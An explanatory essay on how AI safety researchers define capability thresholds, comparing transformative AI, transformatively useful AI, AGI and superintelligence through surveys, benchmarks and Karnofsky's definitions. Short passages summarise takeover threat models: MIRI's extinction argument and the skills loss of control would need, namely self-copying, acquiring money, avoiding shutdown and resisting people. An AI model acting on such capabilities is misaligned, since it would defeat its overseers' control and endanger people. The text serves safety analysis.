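# Transformative AI and transformatively useful AI: two definitions of the point at which AI matters most for safety

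## What a capability threshold is for

Transformative AI and transformatively useful AI are capability thresholds, which are named levels of how much an AI system can do and how well. People who study the risks of advanced AI use these thresholds because they expect the stakes to change at some point between weak systems and very strong ones, and they need a way to refer to that point.

An earlier term was "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought to a wide audience with his 2014 book of that title. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put forward "transformative AI" on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In January 2024, Redwood Research,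 a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety, followed with "transformatively useful AI" in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. This term means AI that can substantially reduce the risk from the AIs that come after it.

Much of the risk comes from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defines misalignment more narrowly, as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. The word "knowingly" excludes mistakes, such as when an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. If a user sets the AI to attack the grid, that is misuse. The paper interprets "knowingly" very broadly, so that even an instinct-like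 bias learned in training can count.

The worst outcome under discussion is an existential catastrophe, an event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of AI experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, on what machines able to do most human jobs would mean for humanity in the long run. Existential catastrophe was the worst of the five possible answers, and respondents gave it an average probability of 18%. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI and 8% among the most-cited authors in the field.

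Whether a misaligned system could do harm on that scale depends on how capable it is. At some level of capability, such a system becomes a danger rather than a nuisance, but probably nothing in the technology will mark that level. Shah and colleagues assume that general capability will not take large sudden jumps as long as its inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually, though it might still rise very fast in calendar time. If they are right, any threshold is one that somebody has chosen for a purpose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets his at the start of his discussion of AI's risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he specifies the level of AI he is talking about.

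### What the line is used for

One use of a capability threshold is forecasting, because nobody can predict when "advanced AI" will arrive without saying what the term means. Müller and Bostrom therefore began their questionnaire by defining "high-level machine intelligence", then asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would exist. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 replied, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

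The forecast date depends on which capability is chosen as the threshold. Müller and Bostrom report an earlier poll, by Baum and colleagues, of 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI. Respondents gave even odds of an AI passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045, fifteen years later than the school exam.

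A forecaster can also reason from one threshold to another. Karnofsky judged that transformative AI was mostly easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence, so the probability of high-level machine intelligence by a given date is a rough minimum for the probability of transformative AI by that date. When Müller and Bostrom's poll asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance of arriving, the most-cited authors gave a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034. Both years were within twenty years of when Karnofsky wrote, and he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI in that period. He did not rely heavily on the poll because he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. He gave more weight to long conversations with a few technical advisers.

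Thresholds also help people decide what to prepare for. When potential harms are severe, safety researchers have to work on protections before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those protections necessary, but they cannot prepare for every conceivable system. Shah and colleagues plan for what a Google DeepMind classification calls "Exceptional AGI", a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. This approach depends on capability increasing without large jumps, so that developers who have prepared for the next increase will have the chance to prepare for the one after it.

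A threshold for this purpose has to be tied to something people can measure. For misuse, Shah and colleagues propose defining the capability level at which serious harm becomes possible, linking it to a score on a set of tests, forecasting when models will reach that score, and having protections ready by then. Twenty participants in a two-day expert workshop took a similar approach to AI that does AI research by itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that they broadly agreed on two thresholds and on four recommendations for developers to act on before their systems reach those thresholds.

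A capability threshold can also define which systems a safety argument covers. Few arguments that an AI is safe hold at every level of capability, so an argument should include a limit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has written a template policy for developers whose models trail well behind the best. A developer that adopts it declares its model safe to build and release, at least as far as catastrophic risk goes, on several conditions, one of which is that the model falls below a "General Capability Threshold". A model above the threshold may still be safe, but the developer can no longer use that argument to show it, and has to move on to more thorough tests and to protections suited to whatever dangerous capabilities the model has.

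### The older terms

"Human-level AI" is the loosest of the older names. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) attributes it to a 2007 paper by John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. But in the early 1970s Donald Michie had already asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to get "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Writers generally mean AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but they differ on which people and at what cost.

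"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has a longer history of definitions. METR's briefing *AGI* traces the term to Mark Gubrud's 1997 *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that fully automated military production would destabilise a confrontation between equals. By AGI, Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in place of human intelligence in more or less any industrial or military operation. In 2016, Karnofsky took his definition from Wikipedia, which described a machine that "could successfully perform any intellectual task that a human being can". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

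"Any intellectual task" leaves no exceptions, while "most economically valuable work" allows many but requires the machine to outperform people, not just equal them. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind divided AGI into five levels, from "Emerging", which matches an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms every skilled person. The "Exceptional" level that Shah and colleagues plan for is the fourth. The chatbots of 2023 already counted as "Emerging" AGI, so a claim that AGI is near or has arrived is almost meaningless until the speaker says which definition they are using.

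Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for their poll to avoid both the phrase "human-level" and any term that respondents already associated with a particular camp. It means a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The definition depends only on the machine's behaviour. They later conceded that they should have been clearer about "most", which could mean most existing professions or the professions in which most people work.

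Bostrom has defined superintelligence twice. Bostrom (1997) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. His 2014 book describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The later wording drops the comparison with the best brains but keeps the breadth, which makes superintelligence the most demanding of the older terms. Experts in the 2012–13 poll expected a gap between HLMI and something like superintelligence, which the questionnaire described as machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that such machines would follow HLMI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

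### Ability, effect, and a part in a plan

All four terms define a threshold by what a system can do. This is convenient because people can check, at least in principle, whether a system meets the threshold by giving it tasks before anyone uses it.

Transformative AI is a threshold defined by a system's effects on the world. AGI and superintelligence refer instead to capabilities, according to *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone favour the term "transformative AI" because "human-level" and "general" direct attention to systems that resemble people, but a narrow technology can also change history. Nuclear weapons, for example, have few uses but permanently changed war and diplomacy.

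The drawback of an effect threshold is that effects depend on much more than the AI system. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that AI could already support mass surveillance for a government willing to pay, and that whether this permanently weakens dissent depends more on politics than on technology. Two identical systems could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because they were introduced in different countries. An effect also cannot be observed until it has happened, so anyone who wants to act beforehand has to predict it, probably starting from what the system can do.

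The threshold for transformatively useful AI is defined by the part a system plays in a plan. Redwood's plan is to lower the risk from later AIs, and an AI reaches the threshold when it could contribute substantially to that. It doesn't have to match humans at any particular task or have a noticeable effect on the economy. The definition suits people working on that plan, but it would not suit a finance ministry trying to forecast unemployment.

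A threshold's name is a poor guide to whether it measures an AI's abilities or its effects. METR lists definitions of AGI based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* uses "transformative AI" for a level of ability, roughly that of an AI that could replace a human in any job done remotely. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, groups AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence together as capability milestones. Some measures deliberately fall between the two kinds. Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* grades AIs by how much they speed up the work of an AI company's staff. This is an effect, but he chose it because it depends less on outside factors, such as the supply of computing power, than overall progress does.

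A hypothetical case shows the differences most clearly. Suppose an AI is brilliant at designing drugs but can do nothing else, not even write a letter or plan a journey. Judged by ability, it meets none of the older definitions, because drug design is one profession among thousands.

An AI that designs drugs might well count as transformative if judged by its effects. If its drugs ended most cancers and infections and added decades to healthy life, the change could plausibly be comparable to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted the term to include AIs that speed up some highly important area of science while remaining limited elsewhere. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* lists faster medical research among the ways AI might first become a big deal. But the AI's effects also depend on circumstances outside it. If every drug spends ten years in trials and sells at a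 price few can pay, the same AI with the same molecules may fall well short.

An AI that is brilliant only at medical research almost certainly fails Redwood's definition when judged by its role in Redwood's plan, because a cure for cancer does nothing to make the next generation of AI systems safer. New antivirals might blunt an attack if a misaligned AI one day used an engineered virus against people, but that is only one of many routes to disaster, so calling this a substantial reduction in the risk seems a stretch. If the AI were instead just as brilliant at AI safety research and nothing else, it would be the kind of AI Redwood's definition was written to identify, even though it would still fail every test of general ability.

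## Why "human-level" is a poor threshold

An AI that is excellent at safety research but poor at everything else could change the risks from AI without ever reaching human level. This is one of at least five independent reasons to doubt that human-level ability is the right threshold, and some of them are much stronger than others.

### Uneven abilities

An AI's skills improve at different rates, so by the time it matches people at whatever it does worst, it will probably have surpassed them at most other things. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument. MIRI expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and strong AIs to fall well outside the human range, which would mean that no AI is ever human-level.

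Two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seem to fit the pattern. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and the research organisation Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

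Astra scored only 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal. People can solve every game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If the scores are taken at face value, Astra is near-perfect at mathematics but worse than ordinary people at puzzle games.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Astra's 62.7% measures how efficiently it played, not the share of games it solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score on each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%, and taking fewer actions than the human adds nothing to the score. That human is the second-best of ten first-time players.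 An AI that solved every level with about 26% more actions than that player would score roughly 63%, and most of the other nine players would also score below 100%. ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

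ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, though he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. So much of the gap between Astra's mathematics and its game-playing may come down to whether it can get at its own earlier reasoning. (One could reply that people bring their memory with them, and that an AI which needs help with this does lack something.)

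Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* provides better evidence of unevenness by splitting Epoch's overall index of AI capability by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The difference is small and is between two AIs, so we can learn little from it about people.

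In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick compares AI with people directly. He sets a deliberately modest standard, which is that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model than Astra, almost meets this standard but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

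Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, give some idea of these gaps. Teams of experts used it on biology problems, and graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it, according to Anthropic's report on the model, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But no team's submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. A colleague who could do three weeks of reading and computation in two days, but couldn't tell whether the resulting idea was new, would be hard to place on a scale of human ability.

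Uneven capabilities are a serious problem for any definition that requires an AI to match people at everything, but much less of a problem for definitions that only require it to match them at most things. An AI with a few persistent weaknesses can still be as good as people at most professions, and AI will reach that level at some date, even if nobody can say exactly when.

### Which human, with how much time and money

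ARC-AGI-3 also shows that whether an AI counts as human-level depends on which humans it is compared with. In one set of figures, Astra falls short of the second-best of ten players. In another, it beats the median player on nearly every level. Mollick compares AI with most experts, Müller and Bostrom chose a typical human, and Shah and colleagues plan for an AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults. An AI might reach these thresholds years apart.

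An AI's performance also depends on time and money. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved as of August 2026. Each AI had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

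It is hard to say whether that is above or below human level. Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems when the test was put together, so on this list Astra did better than every mathematician who had tried. But Bloom picked these problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and $300 would buy only a few hours of a professional mathematician's time. A strong mathematician given five years might well solve more than two, and Astra might also solve more with $30,000 a problem.

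Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the budget because announcements of AI breakthroughs in mathematics often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and the failures. A lower score can also cost more. Astra's best run on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000. At a medium reasoning setting, ARC Prize spent about $48,000 for a score of 38.6%, because the model used more moves and each move costs money.

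People who don't specify any of this can hold almost any opinion about whether AI has reached human level. After Astra's launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". Entrepreneur contrasts this with the view of Manolo Remiddi, who thinks AI becomes AGI when you can trust its output without checking it, a standard that most employees wouldn't meet either.

This objection is the easiest to answer. A writer can make "human-level" definite by specifying the kind of person, the time allowed and the budget. But there are dozens of such levels, and the writer then has to explain why the stakes change at one in particular.

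### Large effects from partial abilities

An AI can have large effects without resembling a person. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected machines that could replace people in any function of an organisation, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that he discussed them only in economic terms.

The effects of current AI are some evidence that partial abilities are enough. According to thezvi, METR recently estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate is for an internal model that differs somewhat from the released Mythos 5.2, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close. If the estimate is close to right, systems that still have the gaps Mollick describes have nearly doubled the pace of work in one of the fields that matter most.

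A good counterargument is that it does matter whether AI can do all of the work, at least for the largest effects, because the part left to people limits the speed of the whole project. If AI instantly does four-fifths of the work and people do the rest as slowly as before, the project goes five times faster, and no improvement in the AI can speed it up further as long as people do that fifth. If people keep only 1% of the work, the limit is a hundredfold. The limit disappears only when no step needs a person.

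But a fivefold speed-up in a field like medicine or energy would be enormous. And an AI doesn't necessarily have to match people at a step to take it over. Chess programs probably had worse intuition than the grandmasters they first beat, and won because they could search many more positions. An AI with mediocre taste in research questions might make up for it by trying every promising question at once, if the experiments are quick and easy to run. If each experiment takes a year and a laboratory, this probably won't work, and people will still have to choose the questions.

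### Copies, speed and price

The term "human-level" covers cases with very different effects on the world. Suppose a company builds an AI exactly as good as a competent engineer. If the company can run only one copy, at a person's speed and for the price of a salary, it has in effect hired one more engineer. If it can run ten thousand copies, each at ten times the speed and a hundredth of the price, the effect is far greater, even though the quality of the work is the same.

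Anthropic has given a demonstration of the second kind. One of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies working around the clock for eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The result booted on a laptop and had its own drivers, windows, login screen and installer. If all the copies ran throughout, they worked about 190,000 hours, roughly a century of full-time work for one person. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and an hour of a copy's work may be worth far less than an hour of a good engineer's. Still, no employer could expect a thousand engineers hired for eight days to produce a comparable result.

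Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. A million tokens is very roughly seven novels' worth of text.

MIRI takes the point about speed much further. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, so MIRI suggests thinking of superintelligence, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists working at ten thousand times human speed. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Switching speed seems a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks, because a model needs a vast number of operations to produce a single word. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow the scientists down, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter, but it argues that they would plan carefully and run many simulations, as the designers of space probes already do.

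Even without the more extreme figures, this is probably the strongest objection, since it applies even after someone has specified exactly which skills and which human to compare. But it depends on price. An AI that matched a top engineer but cost ten times as much to run would change little until the price fell.

### The skills that a threat needs

Danger from AI comes from particular skills, although safety researchers often treat "human-level" as a sign of danger. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the example of an expert who wants to make a new bioweapon and needs only a model that is very good at biology. Large-scale cyberattacks do not require general intelligence either. Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

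An AI's inability to do something is reassuring only if a threat depends on that ability. An AI may lack emotions or a feeling for the deeper nuances of human life, but it needs neither to break into a power company's network. Even weaknesses that look relevant can turn out not to matter. Go programs that beat the best players in ordinary games had a blind spot that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. Someone who discovered the blind spot before seeing those wins might have concluded that the programs were years away from beating a professional.

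This argument works best for misuse, where a person supplies the goal and any missing skills, and is less clear for an AI that acts on its own. Transformer concedes that loss of control does rely on AGI. That may go too far, because copying itself to other computers, getting money and avoiding shutdown are also specific skills. MIRI quotes an Anthropic danger threshold that lists roughly these abilities and doesn't mention generality. But an AI that wanted to keep power against organised human resistance would have to cope with whatever people tried next. That seems to require broad abilities, although human accomplices could supply some of them.

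Nobody has a complete list of the skills each threat requires. Until someone does, an AI's lack of a human ability is some, though weak, evidence that it is safe.

### What the term has going for it

"Human-level AI" is easy to understand. A politician or journalist hearing it for the first time gets roughly the right idea, which is not true of "transformatively useful AI". Forecasting also benefits from a term that stays in use. Michie was asking about adult human level in the early 1970s, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone trace "high-level machine intelligence" to a 2018 paper by Grace and colleagues, who had used it to survey AI researchers, some years after Müller and Bostrom's poll. A survey that dropped the comparison with people altogether would be hard to set beside the older ones. (The definitions have changed between surveys, so the comparison was never very clean.)

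The critics also find human comparisons hard to avoid. Redwood has its own term for the level of AI that matters, but still uses "top human scientists" to describe how capable an AI would be. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People are the only general intelligence anyone has experienced, and "as good as a top scientist" means more to most readers than a score of 170 on an index.

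However, comparing an AI with top scientists at designing experiments is much more modest than calling the whole system human-level. The comparison is limited to particular people and a particular skill, so it still works when the AI's abilities are uneven, and a plan or a threat may well depend on that skill. It doesn't cover the number of copies or their cost, which have to be stated separately. Humans are a reasonable unit of measurement for individual skills, even if there is nothing special about the point at which the whole system reaches human level.

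### The same critique, opposite conclusions

MIRI criticises "human-level" as a threshold, arguing that AI won't stay anywhere near it. MIRI notes that in Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year, and AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human in three days. There is little reason to expect AI to stop at human level, since human brains are limited by accidents of biology such as the width of the birth canal, while a developer can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI thinks superintelligence would follow quickly and, if built with anything like current methods, would probably kill everyone.

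MIRI claims in its essay that AI vastly outstrips every human at a task "as soon as AI can do X at all (or very soon afterwards)". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood replied in the comments that this seemed false for Go, chess, mathematics, writing essays, writing code and recognising dogs in photographs. A defender of the essay agreed that the passage was hyperbolic, and said that Go programs took about eight years to get from playing at all to far surpassing people, and chess programs about forty.

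The same defender suggested a narrower version of the claim. Suppose a job requires spotting dogs with an error rate below 10%, and a skilled person manages 5%. A program with an error rate of 12% is useless for this, but one that reaches 9% is good enough. Because it is also faster, cheaper and never bored, it replaces people almost immediately. That seems right, and it shows that being cheap and easy to copy can matter more than skill. But the program is still worse than a skilled person at recognising dogs, so the example doesn't support the idea that AI quickly goes far beyond human ability.

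Redwood's side of the argument accepts that abilities are uneven but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, uses the term "human-level-ish AIs", and by adding "-ish" he concedes most of what the critics of "human-level" say. He thinks these AIs might exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, and that people could study them and use them for safety work in the meantime.

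Uneven progress across skills doesn't by itself support MIRI's view that AI will pass through the human range quickly. If AI passes people at different skills in different years, it spends longer being better at some things and worse at others, so there is more time when it could be useful without being overwhelming. MIRI's view also depends on assuming that each important skill improves very fast once AI has it at all. AI took eight years to pass through the human range in Go and forty in chess, which gives that assumption little support.

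## The 2016 definition of transformative AI

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by the size of the change it brings about, so his definition doesn't depend on how fast AI passes through the human range. Open Philanthropy wanted a term like this to help it decide which causes to fund. It judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, and tried to imagine the largest effect each could have, however unlikely. Karnofsky explained that in US policy this meant reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he thought it was appropriate to compare the effect with something bigger, the most significant developments in history.

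Karnofsky chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions because he believed both had changed civilisation fundamentally and permanently. Both seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people developed by using their intelligence, so machines that supplied more intelligence might plausibly start another revolution. Two have happened in roughly 10,000 years, one within the last 300, so he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

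### A short definition and a detailed one

His post of May 2016 contains two definitions. Under the short one, AI has to precipitate a transition on the scale of either revolution, or larger. Karnofsky called this "rough" and wrote the detailed definition because the short one left so much to judgement. Under the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions. He didn't name them, but they are easier to follow with labels:

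- The scientist condition: AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology, without human help, where people eventually credit that technology with being the main driver of a transition as large as the two revolutions.
- The jobs condition: AI that could do, without help and for roughly what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, or both.
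- The technology condition: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre, which becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky required that an AI meeting the scientist condition be able to work alone, so that it would be clearly distinct from the AI of 2016. He did not expect it to work alone in practice, since people and AI together might well make faster progress.

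The jobs condition refers to the jobs of 2016 because any job that AI takes over completely drops out of later counts of what people do for a living. If the condition referred to current jobs instead, AI could keep falling short of half of them, however much work it took over.

The choice between jobs and wages also matters, because AI can meet the condition on either measure. Software that could do most office work but not physical work such as picking tomatoes would cover a much larger share of wages than of jobs, because an office worker in a rich country earns many times what a farm labourer in a poor one does. Covering most jobs would probably require capable robots as well. AI might therefore meet the condition on wages years before it could do most people's jobs.

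### Meeting one definition without the other

Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one. The short definition describes what AI causes, while much of the detailed definition describes what AI could do.

Suppose a company builds an AI that can do almost any job for the price of a worker's salary, but governments ban it the same week and the ban holds. The AI is transformative under the detailed definition, because it met the jobs condition as soon as it was finished, but not under the short one, because nobody uses it and the world carries on as before.

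Even without a ban, an AI could meet the jobs condition and change little. The condition only requires the AI to cost about as much as a person, and an employer has little reason to replace staff with something that does the same work for the same money. Karnofsky answers that an AI with such broad abilities would probably be far better than people at some things, and could change the world through them. That seems likely, but it is a prediction and doesn't follow from the definition.

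Suppose an AI makes energy researchers ten times faster. It reads everything and does the calculations, but people still have to run the experiments and decide which results to believe. Within twenty years the researchers find a way to make extremely cheap, clean energy, which changes the world as much as coal and steam did. Such energy is on Karnofsky's list of developments that might be transformative. The AI precipitated the transition, so it meets the short definition. It fails the scientist condition because it needed human help, and the jobs condition because it can do only a small part of the world's work. It also fails the technology condition, because a power station is not a technology with AI at its centre.

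One of Karnofsky's examples may fall into the same gap. He imagined AI that could analyse the scientific literature, come up with hypotheses and design experiments to test them. He didn't say it could carry out the experiments, though doing so is surely one of "all the necessary functions" of scientists in most fields. He would presumably have counted it anyway, since he described the detailed definition as "far from precise".

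### What AI could do and what happens

The detailed definition mixes two kinds of requirement, and the proportions differ from one condition to the next.

| | What the AI must be able to do | What must actually happen |
|---|---|---|
| Short definition | Nothing in particular | AI brings about a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Scientist condition | All the scientists' work on some technology, unaided | The technology drives such a transition, and people widely credit it with doing so |
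| Jobs condition | The tasks of most 2016 jobs, or of over half of world wages, at about human cost | Nothing |
| Technology condition | Enough to drive such a transition | On the most natural reading, the transition takes place |

The mixture has some strange results. Under the scientist condition, the AI has to be able to develop the technology, but doesn't have to actually develop it. If human chemists invent a material in 2040 that brings about the transition, and an unused AI could have invented it in 2039, then that AI was transformative. Nobody could have known this in 2039, because the transition hadn't happened yet.

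Karnofsky wanted the detailed definition to help people judge whether transformative AI had arrived. The jobs condition does this fairly well, since someone can give an AI a large sample of tasks and add up the cost. The other two conditions leave much of the judgement to historians.

The word "precipitates" in the short definition causes a similar problem. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates it with two imaginary AIs. If AI made no further progress, the AI of 2025 would take ten years to cause a transition like the industrial revolution, and the AI of 2026 would take one year. The 2026 AI precipitates the transition because it would finish first, but the 2025 AI could also have done so. If the 2025 AI counts as transformative, the term seems to miss the point people care about, when things start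 to change quickly. According to the post, some forecasters think existing AI would eventually transform the world, so on some readings of the definition they believe that transformative AI is already here.

### Broader than AGI or superintelligence

The jobs condition helps explain why Karnofsky considered his term mostly less restrictive than the older ones. An AI that counts as a superintelligence, AGI or high-level machine intelligence can do most human work, so it would probably meet that condition. The exception is an AI that costs more than the people it would replace, according to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy post. Karnofsky considered this discrepancy minor because computing usually gets cheaper quickly.

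The reverse doesn't hold, since better-than-human performance in a few fields could be enough. A transformative AI needn't have consciousness or emotions either. Besides his scientific examples, Karnofsky mentioned surveillance. A government can already record more conversations than it could hire people to listen to, and AI could do the listening. He left open whether this would be transformative, because that would depend on how events unfolded.

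He included systems like these for two reasons. Their benefits and risks could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. They also affected his forecast, because he thought there were many possible routes to transformative AI, some of which didn't involve reproducing most of what the human brain does.

It was easier in 2016 than it is now to imagine narrow AI systems transforming the world. One of the successes Karnofsky cited was a 2015 system that played many Atari games about as well as people, but its developers trained a separate copy for each game. A single model now writes software, proves theorems and helps with biology, so the first AI to transform the world may well be broad. Karnofsky's definition would then be broader than necessary, but still valid.

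This breadth makes the definition less useful for safety work. Grouping automated scientists with mass surveillance is reasonable for a funder deciding whether AI matters, because either would matter enormously. But a researcher deciding what to protect against needs to know which of them is coming, and the term "transformative AI" doesn't specify that.

### Muehlhauser's six measures

Open Philanthropy found that most people misunderstood the short definition. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) blamed this partly on the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which people often use for the effects of AI and other new technologies. The phrase sounds like Karnofsky's definition but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show how large a change he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history.

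The measures come from *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a longer personal project by Muehlhauser. They are life expectancy at birth, economic output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person uses (including food), war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. Muehlhauser used war-making capacity, an odd measure of human progress, as a stand-in for technology in general. A society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly goods and passengers, and historians have unusually good records of wars.

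All six lines are almost flat for nearly three thousand years and then turn sharply. Average life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Output per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. On these charts, the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars are small compared with that turn.

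This sets a higher threshold than many readers would guess. Muehlhauser thought that even a universal cure for cancer would probably have a vastly smaller effect than AI that could automate most human labour, so an AI that designed drugs would have to do much more than cure cancer to be transformative in his sense.

It also makes one of Karnofsky's examples look doubtful. He suggested that AI might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, but that revolution barely shows on Muehlhauser's charts. A similar speed-up today might have much larger effects, since modern economies can turn discoveries into products far more quickly, but the comparison alone doesn't show that it would.

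Muehlhauser's charts omit happiness and social life because he found no usable long-run data on either. The figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. The charts also leave out the agricultural revolution, because most of it happened before recorded history, so they cover only half of Karnofsky's comparison. Muehlhauser also assumed that the industrial revolution caused the changes that followed, which he said was quite plausibly wrong.

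The timing is a bigger difficulty. In 1850, output per person was only about 50% higher than the best pre-industrial figure, and most of the growth up to 2000 came after 1900. Electricity, antibiotics and computers, which people often credit to later revolutions, contributed to that growth. The industrial revolution looks so much larger than anything else partly because its total includes everything that came after it.

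Muehlhauser partly dealt with this in a footnote. He suggested that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been more or less guaranteed, even though hardly any of them had appeared. Open Philanthropy's forecast was about AI "locking in" a transition of that size, and the effects might take much longer. On this reading, the imaginary AI of 2025 would count as transformative if the transition was already practically certain. That gives a clearer rule for dating transformative AI, but someone living in 1810 would have found it very hard to apply the same rule to the industrial revolution.

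### The forecast of at least 10%

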